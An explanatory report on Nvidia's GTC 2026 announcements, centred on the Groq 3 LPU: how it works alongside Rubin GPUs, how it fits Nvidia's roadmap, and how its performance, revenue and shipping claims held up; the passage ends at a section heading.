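Huang presented these chips mostly as parts of larger machines. He told the audience that he used to hold up a single chip in the days of Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, and called that "just adorable." Vera Rubin now meant a whole system, which Nvidia builds from five kinds of rack.

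| Rack | What it contains | What was new in March |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs | Very little; Nvidia presented it in January |
| Vera CPU rack | 256 Vera CPUs, to run the ordinary programs and databases that AI agents use | The rack, but not the CPU |
| Groq 3 LPX | 256 Groq 3 LPUs | Both the rack and the chip |
| BlueField-4 STX | Storage for KV caches | The name and the rack design; the storage system dates from January |
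| Spectrum-6 SPX | Switches that connect the other racks | The rack, but not the switch |

A full installation has 40 racks with 1,152 Rubin GPUs between them, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026).

It could be hard to tell a new product from a renamed one, as with the storage rack. In *GTC 2026 recap*, a rather sceptical account by an attendee, Lockwood (2026) complained that the storage platform had changed names three times in three months. He privately asked several people about it, and none of them knew what it was for.

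### The roadmap to 2028

Huang also showed hardware planned for 2027. Rubin Ultra is a larger version of Rubin, with four big pieces of silicon in each GPU instead of two, and a terabyte of HBM. The Decoder reports a speed of 100 petaflops with four-bit numbers, twice that of Rubin. Four of these GPUs and two Vera CPUs sit on a compute node, a tray that slides vertically into a new rack called Kyber. Each Kyber rack joins 144 GPUs into one machine.

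The audience had not seen this version of the node before, but Nvidia had announced Rubin Ultra and exhibited a prototype of Kyber a year earlier. Lockwood compared the two versions of the rack and found that the new one had 36 compute trays, down from 72. He suspected that Nvidia had given data-centre operators too little time to prepare for the original, which needed 600 kilowatts.

Nvidia's rack names make such comparisons harder. In 2025, the company called the 72-GPU Rubin rack "NVL144" because it was counting pieces of silicon instead of whole GPUs. It has since gone back to counting GPUs, and NVL144 now means a Kyber rack with 144 of them.

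Huang went through the roadmap in less than four minutes, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). The table combines what he said with details from Lockwood and The Decoder.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Feynman |
| CPU | Vera | Vera | Rosa |
| LPU | LP30 (the Groq 3 LPU) | LP35 | LP40 |
| GPUs that work as one machine | 72 | 72 or 144, or 576 with optical links | 72 or 144, or 1,152 with optical links |

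Nvidia needs optical links between racks because copper cables work only over short distances at these speeds. Lockwood, who found little to excite him at the conference, called the optical links a "genuinely new and exciting development".

Unlike the LP30, the LP35 will support NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit number format. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes the LP35 as a minor refresh of the LP30. Nvidia's engineers and the former Groq team are working together on the LP40, a more ambitious design. Lockwood expects the LP40 to connect directly to GPUs through NVLink, the link GPUs use to connect to each other.

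Huang did little more than list Feynman's parts: a new GPU, the LP40, the Rosa CPU and new networking chips. Peddie (2026) writes in *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* that Feynman will stack pieces of GPU silicon, use custom HBM, and be Nvidia's first product on TSMC's A16 process, and that Intel will supply the packaging for one part. Huang mentioned none of this aloud, so Peddie presumably got it from the slides or from other sources. Lockwood thought Huang had said less about Feynman than a year earlier, and took this as a sign that the design might still change.

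The last piece of data-centre hardware Huang presented was Vera Rubin Space-1, a computer for data centres in orbit. He spent less than a minute on it. Nvidia's engineers still had to work out how to cool it, since there is no air in space to carry heat away.

At GTC, Nvidia did not mention the Rubin CPX, a processor for very long prompts that it had announced in September 2025. Lockwood concluded that the company had cancelled it and replaced it with the Groq chip, which does a different job. He considered this embarrassing for Nvidia because chipmakers usually drop failed designs before announcing them.

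### The case for the Groq 3 LPU

Huang introduced the Groq chip about 75 minutes into the keynote, showing a tray of eight. "This is the LP 30," he said. "The world's never seen it." He said that everything people had seen from Groq until then was the first version, and this was the third. In February, the Korea Economic Daily had quoted him as promising "several new chips the world has never seen before".

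The wording alone proves little, even though the match is striking. The February sentence had probably been translated from English into Korean and back. Huang also uses this kind of phrase often. Less than 20 minutes later in the keynote, he promised token generation speeds "the world's never seen", and he later spoke of "the largest computer the world's ever seen".

A better argument is that the other chips don't fit Huang's promise. If the promise was accurate, he meant chips that Nvidia had not shown by 14 February and would show at GTC. That excludes the six chips from January. Rubin Ultra and Feynman had been on the public roadmap since 2025. The Groq 3 LPU meets both conditions and was a finished product.

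The timing also fits. Huang said on 16 March that the LP30 was in volume production. An advanced chip spends months in the factory, so he must have known by mid-February that he would have one to show. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* assumed that most of the development took place before the licensing deal in December, and SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had no part in the design.

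Eleven days after the dinner, Huang told investors that he would share more about Groq at GTC. He was probably already planning to do so when he spoke to the newspaper.

### The objections

Huang promised several chips, and the LP30 is only one. He could have been counting others that first appeared on the March roadmap, such as the LP35, the LP40 and the Rosa CPU. But he said in February that Nvidia had "prepared" the chips, an odd word for products due in 2027 and 2028. According to SemiAnalysis, the LP35 still needed a new tape-out, when a chipmaker sends the final design to the factory.

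Huang may also have been speaking loosely. Nvidia's March press release called all seven Vera Rubin chips new, although six had been public for ten weeks. If Huang used the word in the same way, "several new chips" could have meant the Vera Rubin platform, and "never seen before" was an exaggeration. This is quite plausible, since he had just spent an evening thanking engineers for their work on Vera Rubin. Even then, he would have been including the Groq 3 LPU, which was one of the seven.

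Among single chips, Rubin Ultra is the strongest other candidate. It uses a lot of HBM, which would fit a promise made after dinner with SK Hynix's engineers, and Huang showed its compute node on stage. But Nvidia had announced the name a year earlier, and Huang said in the keynote that the chip was still "taping out", so the node he showed is very unlikely to have contained finished Rubin Ultra GPUs.

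The dinner is some evidence that Huang did not mean the Groq chip, the LP30, because that chip uses no HBM and is made by Samsung, which Huang thanked from the stage. In Bloomingbit's article, his compliment to the memory engineers follows the promise, but he may have made it at another point in the conversation, so it is weak evidence about which chip he meant.

### Did Huang ever confirm it?

Huang had a good opportunity to explain the promise just after the keynote, when Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, interviewed him. In *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Thompson asks several questions about Groq and brings up the dinners, joking that "we saw all the soju drinking and fried chickens". Huang laughs and talks about planning his supply chain, but neither man mentions the promise.

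In the interview, Huang said that Nvidia had started working with Groq "maybe" six months before the companies announced their deal, which would be around June 2025. If he remembered correctly, Nvidia was already working with Groq when it announced the Rubin CPX that September. He also said he would have chosen Groq's architecture even if he had known about OpenAI's contract with Cerebras.

No other interview seems to confirm which chip Huang meant either, so the identification depends on circumstantial evidence, though that evidence is strong. Huang almost certainly had the Groq 3 LPU in mind as one of his "several new chips", because it fits the strict reading of his promise better than any other product and also fits the loose one. He probably also considered it the most important of them, though the evidence for that is thinner. There is no good reason to think he meant this chip alone,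 since the singular "chip" in the headlines probably came from translation.

### Was the world surprised?

People who followed Nvidia closely already knew a Groq-based chip was coming. The Wall Street Journal had reported it on 27 February. On 15 March, the day before the keynote, Financial News (2026) cited sources who expected Huang to introduce an inference chip that would use Groq's technology and be cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs.

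They did not know how Nvidia would use it. Zuhair wrote in *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq's LPX to Break Into Inference* that the debate over its plans for Groq had gone on "for quite some time". One possibility was a stand-alone product that would compete with GPUs for some customers. Nvidia instead put the LPUs in a separate rack that works beside the GPUs, and both kinds of chip help produce every token. Huang advised most customers not to buy the LPU rack. He said customers with mainly high-volume work should use only Vera Rubin, while those with a lot of valuable programming work might add Groq to about a quarter of their data centre.

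Thompson also pressed Huang on the reversal that the analyst Holger Mueller had pointed out before the conference. Nvidia's GPUs were once supposed to cover the full range of inference, from cheap bulk processing to very fast responses. "But now you're here saying, 'Well, it doesn't quite cover the whole thing'," Thompson said. Huang replied that his GPUs still covered the range better than any other system, and that Groq extended it at the fastest end. He said the demand for speed had come from coding agents, whose users were valuable enough to justify paying for it. His explanation was reasonable, but he was conceding that Nvidia's GPUs were not the best choice for everything.

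Specialists were the most impressed. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan called the combination of the Groq 3 LPU with Vera Rubin "the most architecturally significant product announcement" of the event, according to Sherwood News' *Nvidia keeps giving Wall Street everything it wants*. He thought it would let Nvidia compete in low-latency inference, where more specialised chips had traditionally had an advantage. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein, who had been wry about the Groq licence in December, now wondered "how anyone else can compete with this", referring to Nvidia's whole range, including the new LPUs.

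In South Korea, where the promise had first appeared, The Asia Business Daily's *After Joining Hands with Samsung, Will the Game Change?* (2026) called the Groq 3 Nvidia's "secret card". Techzine wrote that the Rubin GPU had drawn most of the attention, but that the Groq chip was a better indication of where the company was heading.

Lockwood was less impressed. He thought the Groq products were "maybe the biggest new announcement" of the conference, but that there had been "more updates than big announcements" overall. The few people he discussed the keynote with agreed that it contained nothing very new or exciting. He also expected the LPU to be hard to use, because customers would have to prepare their models for two very different kinds of processor.

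For the general press, the main news was Huang's forecast of at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and Rubin products through 2027. It made the headlines of Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Makes Trillion-Dollar Forecast at Annual Product Expo* (2026). The Bloomberg Government article mentioned the Groq-based chips in its second paragraph, between the CPUs and the plans for space. The investment firm Wedbush called the forecast a "stunner", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC 2026*.

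Oreskovic (2026) treated the chip as more important in *The day tech stood still to watch the Jensen Huang show*. He wrote for Fortune that Nvidia had to answer how long the data-centre boom would last and whether the company could stay dominant as the market moved from training to inference. Huang answered the first question with the forecast and the second with the racks containing Groq's chips.

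The keynote eventually had 39 million views, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Highlights* (2026), its slide deck about the conference. To illustrate Groq's importance, Nvidia quoted Wccftech repeating the comparison with Mellanox that Huang had made in February.

### Nvidia's shares on the day

Nvidia's shares rose 1.65 per cent on 16 March to close at $183.22. J2T's *Stock Market Today, March 16* (2026) credited the keynote for the rise and reported trading volume nearly 18 per cent above its three-month average. White (2026), in *Nvidia (NVDA) Climbs After First Day of its GTC Conference*, suggested that investors had treated the event as a possible turning point for AI shares.

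The day's trading does not support this. Sherwood News reported that the shares jumped to their high for the day after the $1 trillion forecast, quickly lost that gain, and closed below their price at the start of the presentation. The day's rise therefore came entirely from trading before Huang began to speak. He showed the Groq chip about 20 minutes after the forecast, and Sherwood News mentions no jump in response.

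Early the next day, the shares slipped another 0.4 per cent to $182.42, according to *Nvidia stock fails to rally after Huang's speech but analysts remain bullish* (Roshan, 2026). Investors had known about the chip for more than two weeks and may already have priced it in. It was also a small part of Nvidia's business, with no sales expected until the third quarter.

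## How does the Groq 3 LPU work, and why does it need a GPU beside it?

The Groq 3 LPU keeps a model's weights in SRAM on the processor, where it can read them about eight times as fast as a Rubin GPU reads its HBM4. But each chip holds only 500 megabytes. A large model would need hundreds or thousands of LPUs to hold it, so Nvidia pairs them with GPUs, which have much more memory.

### Fast memory, but very little of it

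Because the processor has to read all the active weights (those the model uses for a given token) each time, decode for a single user has a simple speed limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Nvidia rates the LPU's SRAM at 150 terabytes a second, enough to read all 500 megabytes in 3.3 microseconds. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, which would take about 13 milliseconds to read at the 22 terabytes a second Nvidia gave at GTC, or 15 milliseconds at the 19.2 terabytes a second its product page now lists. If each chip's memory were full of active weights and every token required reading them all once, the GPU could generate at most about 70 tokens a second and the LPU 300,000.

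That comparison overstates the LPU's advantage, because the LPU finishes so quickly mainly by having so little to read. The GPU would need 26 microseconds to read the same half-gigabyte, about eight times as long as the LPU. If the GPU stores its weights as four-bit numbers, the LPU's advantage falls to roughly fourfold. The LPU supports nothing smaller than eight bits, according to ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA*, so it has to read twice as many bytes for the same number of weights.

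| | Groq 3 LPU | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 LPX rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1 | 1 | 256 LPUs | 72 GPUs |
| SRAM or HBM4 | 500 MB | 288 GB | 128 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Bandwidth, terabytes a second | 150 | 19.2 | About 40,000 | 1,400 |
| Eight-bit arithmetic, petaflops | 1.2 | 17.5 | 315 | 1,260 |

The LPU also does much less arithmetic than the GPU, but decode needs little. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026) calculated that a Rubin GPU must perform 758 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy, while a chip like the LPU must perform 8.2. Decode for one user needs about two operations for each eight-bit weight, so it would use less than 0.3 per cent of the GPU's arithmetic capacity and about a quarter of the LPU's. Using all of the GPU's capacity would take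 a batch of nearly 400 users.

Nvidia can't easily fit more SRAM on the chip. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, SemiAnalysis's account of the conference, report that the LPU is already close to the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print in one piece, and that SRAM takes up much of the area. But Nvidia can produce the LPU without using any of its scarce supply of HBM or of TSMC's manufacturing capacity, because the chip needs no HBM and Samsung makes it on a four-nanometre process.

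### What a trillion parameters would need

The largest models have a trillion or more parameters, or weights. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes and fill 2,000 LPUs, or 7.8 racks of 256 LPUs each. Eight racks would leave only 24 gigabytes of SRAM for all users' KV caches combined.

Four Rubin GPUs could hold the same model and still have 152 gigabytes free.

A model that uses only a small part of its weights for each token still needs room for all of them, because the next token may need different ones. Most of the 2,000 LPUs would hold weights that the current token does not use.

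Groq's first chip had even less memory, with 230 megabytes of SRAM. Serving a 70-billion-parameter model took about 576 of those chips in nine racks, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Storing just the weights of a model that size would take 140 of the new chips, at one byte per weight. Even so, More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) questioned whether 128 gigabytes per rack was enough for trillion-parameter models, and suggested that customers might use the racks for smaller models that write code.

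Each token is also expensive, because the weights fill most of an LPU system's SRAM and leave little room for KV caches. The system can therefore serve only a few users at once, and its cost is split among them. Patel and colleagues conclude that LPUs on their own can serve tokens very quickly, but not economically at large scale.

Each LPX rack also has 12 terabytes of DDR5 memory, according to NVIDIA. An operator could keep KV caches there, but the LPUs would have to fetch them from outside the chip, which Groq designed the LPU to avoid.

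### Planning every step in advance

Fast memory is only part of the design. The LPU also works to a fixed schedule, which engineers call deterministic execution.

On an ordinary processor, the time an operation takes can vary. The data may already be in a small, fast memory called a cache, or the processor may have to fetch them from further away. Two parts of the chip may also need the same connection at once. Hardware settles these conflicts as they arise, which is called arbitration, and switches to other work during delays. This improves average speed but makes the timing of any one operation hard to predict.

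Groq removed the caches and the scheduling hardware. A compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, plans everything before the model runs:

1. The compiler gives every weight a fixed address in the SRAM of a particular LPU.
2. It assigns each calculation to a unit on the chip and to a particular clock cycle, the basic tick by which a processor works. Some units multiply matrices, some do simpler arithmetic, some rearrange data, and the rest are memory.
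3. It works out when data will arrive at each unit. Data move sideways across the chip by exactly one position per cycle, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* (2026) explains, so the compiler only has to count the positions between two units.
4. It plans the traffic between chips in the same way, choosing the link and the cycle for every transfer. The receiving LPU has an instruction ready to use the data when they arrive.

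The compiler schedules when each LPU can use a link, so the LPUs never compete for one and need no arbitration. The data packets don't carry an address. Where two LPUs have no direct link, the compiler routes the data through others.

This works only if all the chips keep the same time. Each LPU has its own clock, and the clocks drift apart slightly. According to NVIDIA, hardware in the links corrects for the drift, and software also synchronises the chips at intervals. Hundreds of LPUs can then follow one schedule as if they were a single large processor.

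Groq had used this approach for years. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) describes the same fixed order of calculations and transfers in Groq's earlier racks. The Groq 3 LPU has much faster links, 96 of them running at 112 gigabits a second each. According to Patel and colleagues, Groq never sold its second-generation LPU because that chip's links failed to reach that speed.

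The schedule also makes power use predictable. An LPX rack can request current from its power regulators shortly before the chips need it, which reduces voltage dips by 60 per cent, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026). Chip engineers at the Hot Chips conference applauded when Nvidia presented this in August.

A fixed schedule is awkward when the work depends on the text. Prompts vary in length, for example, and in many models the weights used can change from token to token. The GPUs beside the LPUs don't follow the schedule, and Nvidia passes data between the two through a reprogrammable chip called an FPGA.

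### Why small delays matter with few users

An operator can generate text faster for one user by splitting each matrix of weights among several chips, a technique called tensor parallelism. With 16 chips, each reads and multiplies a sixteenth of the matrix. But the chips must combine their results before the model can continue, and they have to do this many times for every token.

Each exchange takes a fixed time to set up, plus a time that depends on the amount of data. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* points out that extra bandwidth helps less as the amount of data falls, because the setup time stays the same.

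DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, represents each token as 7,168 numbers. If each number takes up one byte, an LPU using all its links could send them in about six nanoseconds. If setting up the transfer took one microsecond, the set-up would account for more than 99 per cent of the total time. With 1,000 users in a batch, sending the data would take about six microseconds, and the same set-up would account for only 15 per cent of the total time.

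This is why deterministic scheduling matters most for small batches. The compiler has already chosen the link and resolved any conflicts, which removes most of the set-up. Irregular delays also matter less in large batches, where they tend to average out.

The LPU also saves time by sending results in small pieces. It calculates and communicates in units of 320 bytes, and can send each piece as soon as it is ready, while still working on the rest of the matrix. In the example above, the 7,168 numbers would make 23 pieces. If the LPU waited for the complete result, its links would be idle during the calculation and the receiving chips would start later. NVIDIA says overlapping calculation and communication is especially useful for small matrices.

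### Three ways to share the work with GPUs

An operator can divide inference between a Vera Rubin NVL72 and LPX racks in three ways.

| Work on the GPUs | Work on the LPUs | Data that cross between them |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | All of decode | The KV cache, once per turn |
| Prefill, and attention during decode | Feed-forward layers during decode | Intermediate results, many times per token |
| The large model, which checks tokens | A small model, which drafts tokens | Draft tokens and corrections |

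The simplest arrangement is to use GPUs for prefill and LPUs for decode. The GPUs process the prompt, build the KV cache and send it to the LPX rack. The LPUs then generate the whole answer. Nothing has to pass between the racks during decode, but the model's weights and the growing cache both have to fit on the LPUs.

That is practical for a medium-sized model. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, needs at least 64 LPUs, according to *Exstill* (2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights would leave about 97 gigabytes of a full rack for KV caches and other data. A trillion-parameter model would need eight racks for its weights alone.

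The best-known arrangement is attention–FFN disaggregation, which splits every layer of the model between the two kinds of chip. FFN stands for feed-forward network.

A layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention lets a token draw information from earlier tokens, using the keys and values in the KV cache. The feed-forward network then works on each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function, and compresses the result to the original length. StorageReview describes this part as roughly the model's store of knowledge. In many large models, the feed-forward network consists of smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

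The two parts need different kinds of memory. The KV cache grows with every token and every user, but the feed-forward weights are the same for everyone and don't grow as the conversation gets longer, so the weights are much easier to fit into a fixed amount of SRAM.

Tschand and colleagues point out that attention would suit an LPU better than the feed-forward layers if only the balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth mattered. Nvidia puts the feed-forward layers on the LPU because their size is predictable. They also run inefficiently on GPUs when there are few users. *Analytical Provisioning for Attention-FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads* (2026) gives this inefficiency as the main reason for splitting the layers between different machines.

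### Following one token through both racks

Suppose a user has asked DeepSeek R1 which planet is the largest, and the model has just written "Jupiter". With this arrangement, it would produce the next token as follows:

1. A GPU converts "Jupiter" into a list of 7,168 numbers.
2. In the first layer, the GPU adds a key and a value for "Jupiter" to the KV cache in its HBM4 and carries out attention over the tokens so far.
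3. The GPU sends the resulting list of numbers to the LPX rack over an Ethernet network. An FPGA converts the signals into the form that the LPUs use.
4. The LPUs put the list through the feed-forward network of the first layer. From the fourth layer on, DeepSeek R1 divides this network into 256 experts plus one that every token uses, so only the LPUs with the selected experts have to work on the token.
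5. The LPUs send back a new list of 7,168 numbers, and the GPU starts on the attention part of the second layer.
6. After the 61st layer, the GPU uses the final list to choose the next token, perhaps "is".

The data cross between the racks 122 times to produce one token. At 1,000 tokens a second, that leaves about eight microseconds per crossing, including the calculation in between. Each transfer is small, so the delay in starting it matters more than the bandwidth of the connection.

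Operators can hide some of this delay by dividing users into several groups. While the LPUs work on one group's tokens, the GPUs handle attention for a second, and a third group's data are in transit. This keeps both kinds of chip busy, but each token still makes all 122 crossings. As conversations grow, attention takes longer and the LPUs have to wait. *Should You Split Decode?* (2026) notes that reading the feed-forward weights faster does not speed up the answer when attention is the slower part.

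The split means the LPUs don't have to store the KV cache, but they still have to store the feed-forward layers, which StorageReview calculated make up 95 to 99 per cent of the weights in several popular open models. DeepSeek R1 has 669 billion parameters in these layers. At one byte each, they would fill 5.2 LPX racks, so an operator would have to install six, rather than the roughly five that StorageReview estimated.

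Newer models may need fewer crossings. In Gemma 4 31B, only ten of the 60 layers use the whole conversation. The other 50 use only the latest 1,024 tokens, so their part of the KV cache stops growing and can fit in SRAM. Tschand and colleagues, who work at Nvidia and Harvard, propose running those 50 layers entirely on the LPUs and using the GPUs only for the ten that need the full cache. That would reduce the crossings from 120 to 20 per token.

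They estimated that for the three models they studied, dividing the work this way would raise the highest speed available to a user by 20 to 50 per cent. The estimate comes from a mathematical model of Rubin and LPX racks, which they checked against measurements on older Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia may already be planning something similar. In August, it said data would pass between the racks once per "full-attention layer", which suggests the other layers could stay on the LPUs.

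### Using the LPUs to write a draft

The remaining arrangement, speculative decoding, keeps the large model entirely on the GPUs. The LPUs run a much smaller model that guesses the next few tokens, and the GPUs use the large model to check them.

After "Jupiter", the small model might suggest "is the largest planet". The large model checks all four tokens in a single pass. If it would have written "biggest" instead of "largest", it keeps "is the", adds "biggest" and discards the rest. The small model then continues from there.

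This saves time because the large model can check four tokens in about the time it takes to write one, since all the tokens share one fetch of the weights, as in prefill. Patel and colleagues put the usual gain at 1.5 to 2 tokens for each pass of the large model. The gain depends on how often the small model guesses correctly, which it does more often in predictable text such as routine code.

The LPU suits the small model, which must generate its guesses one at a time while the GPUs wait. Each rack keeps its own KV cache, so only the draft tokens and the corrections pass between the racks. Storage is also less of a problem, though the small model needs room for its own cache as well as its weights. StorageReview thinks a draft model could fit in the SRAM of a few trays. Patel and colleagues expect such models to need tens of gigabytes, and suggest using the rack's DDR5 memory for the extra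 data.

In all three arrangements, the GPUs provide the memory and arithmetic that the LPUs lack, and are cheaper to run when speed matters less. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia projected at Hot Chips that moving more of the work to LPUs could make the fastest responses up to five times faster, but would make the system as a whole less efficient.

### How close does the rack get to its limit?

The 256 LPUs in a full LPX rack can together read 38.4 petabytes a second, which Nvidia rounds up to 40. Gemma 4 31B has 31 gigabytes of weights at one byte per parameter, so the formula for maximum speed gives a limit of about 1.2 million tokens a second for one user. At two bytes per parameter, the limit is about 600,000. Neither figure includes the time to read the KV cache.

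In August, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on this model with a 100,000-token prompt, less than 0.3 per cent of the one-byte limit. The rack took about 290 microseconds to produce each token, while reading the weights would take 0.8 microseconds if all the chips could work on the same token at once.

Part of the gap comes from dividing the model among the chips. The layers have to run in order, so if different groups of LPUs hold different layers, only one group can work on a given token at a time. In *TokenSimV3*, Bian, Sheng and colleagues (2026) simulated a rack with 16 groups of 16 LPUs, where only 16 chips read weights for the token at a time. This lowers the limit to about 77,000 tokens a second, still more than 20 times the measured speed.

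Most of the remaining time seems to go on fixed delays. Bian and colleagues estimated where the time went for a single user with a prompt of 10,000 tokens:

| Part of the work | Microseconds per token |
|---|---|
| Matrix calculations and attention, including reading from memory | 46 |
| Moving from one operation to the next | 205 |
| Starting exchanges between chips | 61 |
| Total | 312 |

The largest item is the sum of many tiny delays. The simulator allows 0.2 microseconds for each move to a new operation, which implies about 1,000 moves per token.

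This breakdown is an estimate, since Bian and colleagues could not observe the inside of the rack. The layout of 16 groups came from their simulator, and Nvidia may have used another. But the total was within about 5 per cent of the measured speed. After they adjusted the 0.2-microsecond delay slightly to fit the result for the shorter prompt, the simulator also came within 5 per cent of the result for 100,000 tokens.

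The measurements support the same conclusion. The rack was no slower with the 100,000-token prompt than with the 10,000-token one, although it had a larger KV cache to read. If reading memory took up most of the time, the longer prompt should have slowed it down. Gemma's design weakens this evidence a little, because the cache grows in only ten of its layers.

The comparison would be less direct if Nvidia used speculative decoding in the test, since the rack could then produce several tokens in one pass. Each pass would have taken longer than 290 microseconds, leaving the rack even further from its memory limit. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* warns that speculative decoding makes speed depend on the kind of text. Nvidia's faster results on a separate coding test would be consistent with its use.

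Bandwidth alone can't explain the LPU's speed. The 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 can read 1,400 terabytes a second. A similar calculation gives them a theoretical limit of 45,000 tokens a second on the same model, which is more than enough to match the LPX rack. The difficulty is splitting the work on one token across so many chips without losing the time saved, so the LPU's scheduling probably matters at least as much as its fast memory.

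In Bian and colleagues' simulation, faster arithmetic also made almost no difference with one or two users, though it helped with eight. For the fastest responses, they recommend combining several operations into one, so that the chips have fewer delays between operations.

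## Has the Groq 3 LPU done what Nvidia promised?

As of early December 2026, the Groq 3 LPU had only partly done what Nvidia promised. Nvidia had shipped its first production racks, and Artificial Analysis had measured very high speeds on a medium-sized model. But Huang's main promise on 16 March was about how many tokens a data centre could produce per megawatt, and no independent measurement of that seems to have appeared.

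### Thirty-five times more than what?

In a keynote video, Nvidia introduced the Groq 3 LPX rack as an addition to Vera Rubin and promised "35 times more throughput per megawatt" from the two together, according to the company's transcript. Throughput is the number of tokens a data centre produces each second for all its users. Huang measures it per megawatt because a site's power supply is usually fixed. "A one gigawatt factory will never become two," he said.

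Neither the video nor Huang named the system used for comparison. In the same speech, Huang also said that Blackwell delivered 35 times Hopper's performance per watt, but that claim compared two older generations of GPU and did not involve Groq.

The baseline for the Groq claim is most likely Blackwell. Huang was going through a chart one generation at a time, and had just said that Vera Rubin alone raised throughput tenfold over Blackwell in the most valuable part of the market. He said that adding Groq would make the increase there 35-fold, then turned to revenue "relative to Blackwell". On this reading, the LPX racks raise throughput to about 3.5 times what Vera Rubin achieves alone. If he had meant 35 times Vera Rubin, the total gain over Blackwell would be 350-fold, and he would surely have mentioned it.

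The gain applies only to very fast responses. Huang's chart plotted throughput per megawatt against the speed each user gets. At the slow end, he said, the Vera Rubin NVL72 was "exactly the right architecture" and hard to beat even with Groq's help. At the fast end, he compared services running at 400 tokens a second with ones running at 1,000, and said of the higher speed that an NVL72 "simply can't get there."

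He did not give the speed at which the gain reaches 35-fold. The older system must be able to reach that speed, or there would be no throughput to compare against. But a GPU's throughput drops towards zero as it approaches its top speed, so the figure of 35 depends heavily on the speed Nvidia chose, and a slightly faster target can make the multiple much larger.

### Tokens at $150 a million

Huang's case for buying the racks depends on token prices. He expects tokens to become a commodity sold in several grades, with customers paying more for larger models, longer prompts and faster answers. Providing these reduces an operator's throughput, so a better grade earns more only if its price rises by a larger factor than its throughput falls. The last column below shows this calculation using Huang's prices.

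| Price per million tokens | What Huang had in mind | Throughput needed to match the revenue of the $3 tier |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Slow service that attracts users | None would be enough |
| $3 | A larger model, perhaps faster, with longer prompts | 100% |
| $6 | A further step up | 50% |
| $45 | A much smarter and faster service | 6.7% |
| $150 | Extremely fast service for urgent work or long research | 2% |

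An operator charging $150 could earn as much as in the $3 tier with a fiftieth as many tokens, so a machine that is inefficient for ordinary work could still be profitable.

However, the $150 tier was hypothetical. Huang introduced it with "maybe one day". He gave the example of a researcher using 50 million tokens a day, which would cost $7,500, a sum he thought a research team would hardly notice. At 1,000 tokens a second, a single agent would take almost 14 hours to generate that many. Some teams may well use that many tokens, but his example doesn't show how many teams would pay that price.

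Huang also calculated that a one-gigawatt data centre would earn five times as much with Vera Rubin as with Blackwell if it divided its power equally among free, medium, high and premium tiers. He called the example "simplistic", and the equal split favours fast hardware, because a real operator can sell only as much premium service as its customers want. He compared revenue, not profit, so the calculation left out the price of the new racks.

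Huang advised buyers to add Groq to "maybe 25%" of a data centre, and only for work such as coding. An operator who followed that advice could not expect anything like the chart's 35-fold gain across the whole site.

### "Full production", in March and in August

Nvidia said in March that the Groq 3 LPU was in "full production", and Huang added that it would ship in the second half of the year, "probably about Q3 timeframe".

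On 24 August, NVIDIA announced that the Groq 3 LPX, the complete rack that customers buy, was in full production. The March statement covered the LPU, the chip that goes into the rack. The two announcements are easy to confuse, and *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) described the LPX as a new chip announced that day. Both statements could be true, because a manufacturer has to make the chips before it can assemble and test the racks, but neither meant that a customer had a rack running.

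Nvidia named Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, as the first AI cloud to adopt the LPX. Nvidia said the racks "will boost" the speed of Nebius's service for running models. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, said the racks would start running in Nebius's data centres later in the year, alongside Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs, according to *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026) by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

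The next news of deliveries came on 1 December, when Ian Buck, the vice president in charge of Nvidia's large data-centre business, said at the company's GTC conference in Washington that the first production LPX racks had shipped. *黄仁勋在闭门问询中错过GTC，英伟达收涨2.7%* (郑, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported the remark but gave no recipient or shipping date. Buck spoke in place of Huang, whom members of the House of Representatives were questioning in private that day after a period of upheaval in Nvidia's leadership. Huang returned to the company's stage the next day, according to AFP's *Between hearings, Huang makes return to Nvidia stage* (2026).

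Nvidia may therefore have met Huang's third-quarter schedule, but Buck's remark does not confirm it. The quarter ended on 30 September by the calendar and in late October by Nvidia's accounts, and the first racks could have shipped before or after either date. They did ship in the second half of the year, as Huang had promised.

It is also unclear whether anyone was paying for tokens from them yet. Nebius probably received some of the first racks, given Nvidia's announcement in August, but it would have had to install them, load models onto them and open the service before its customers could use them. 郑's account of the Washington event doesn't confirm that Nebius had done this.

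### Did OpenAI order it?

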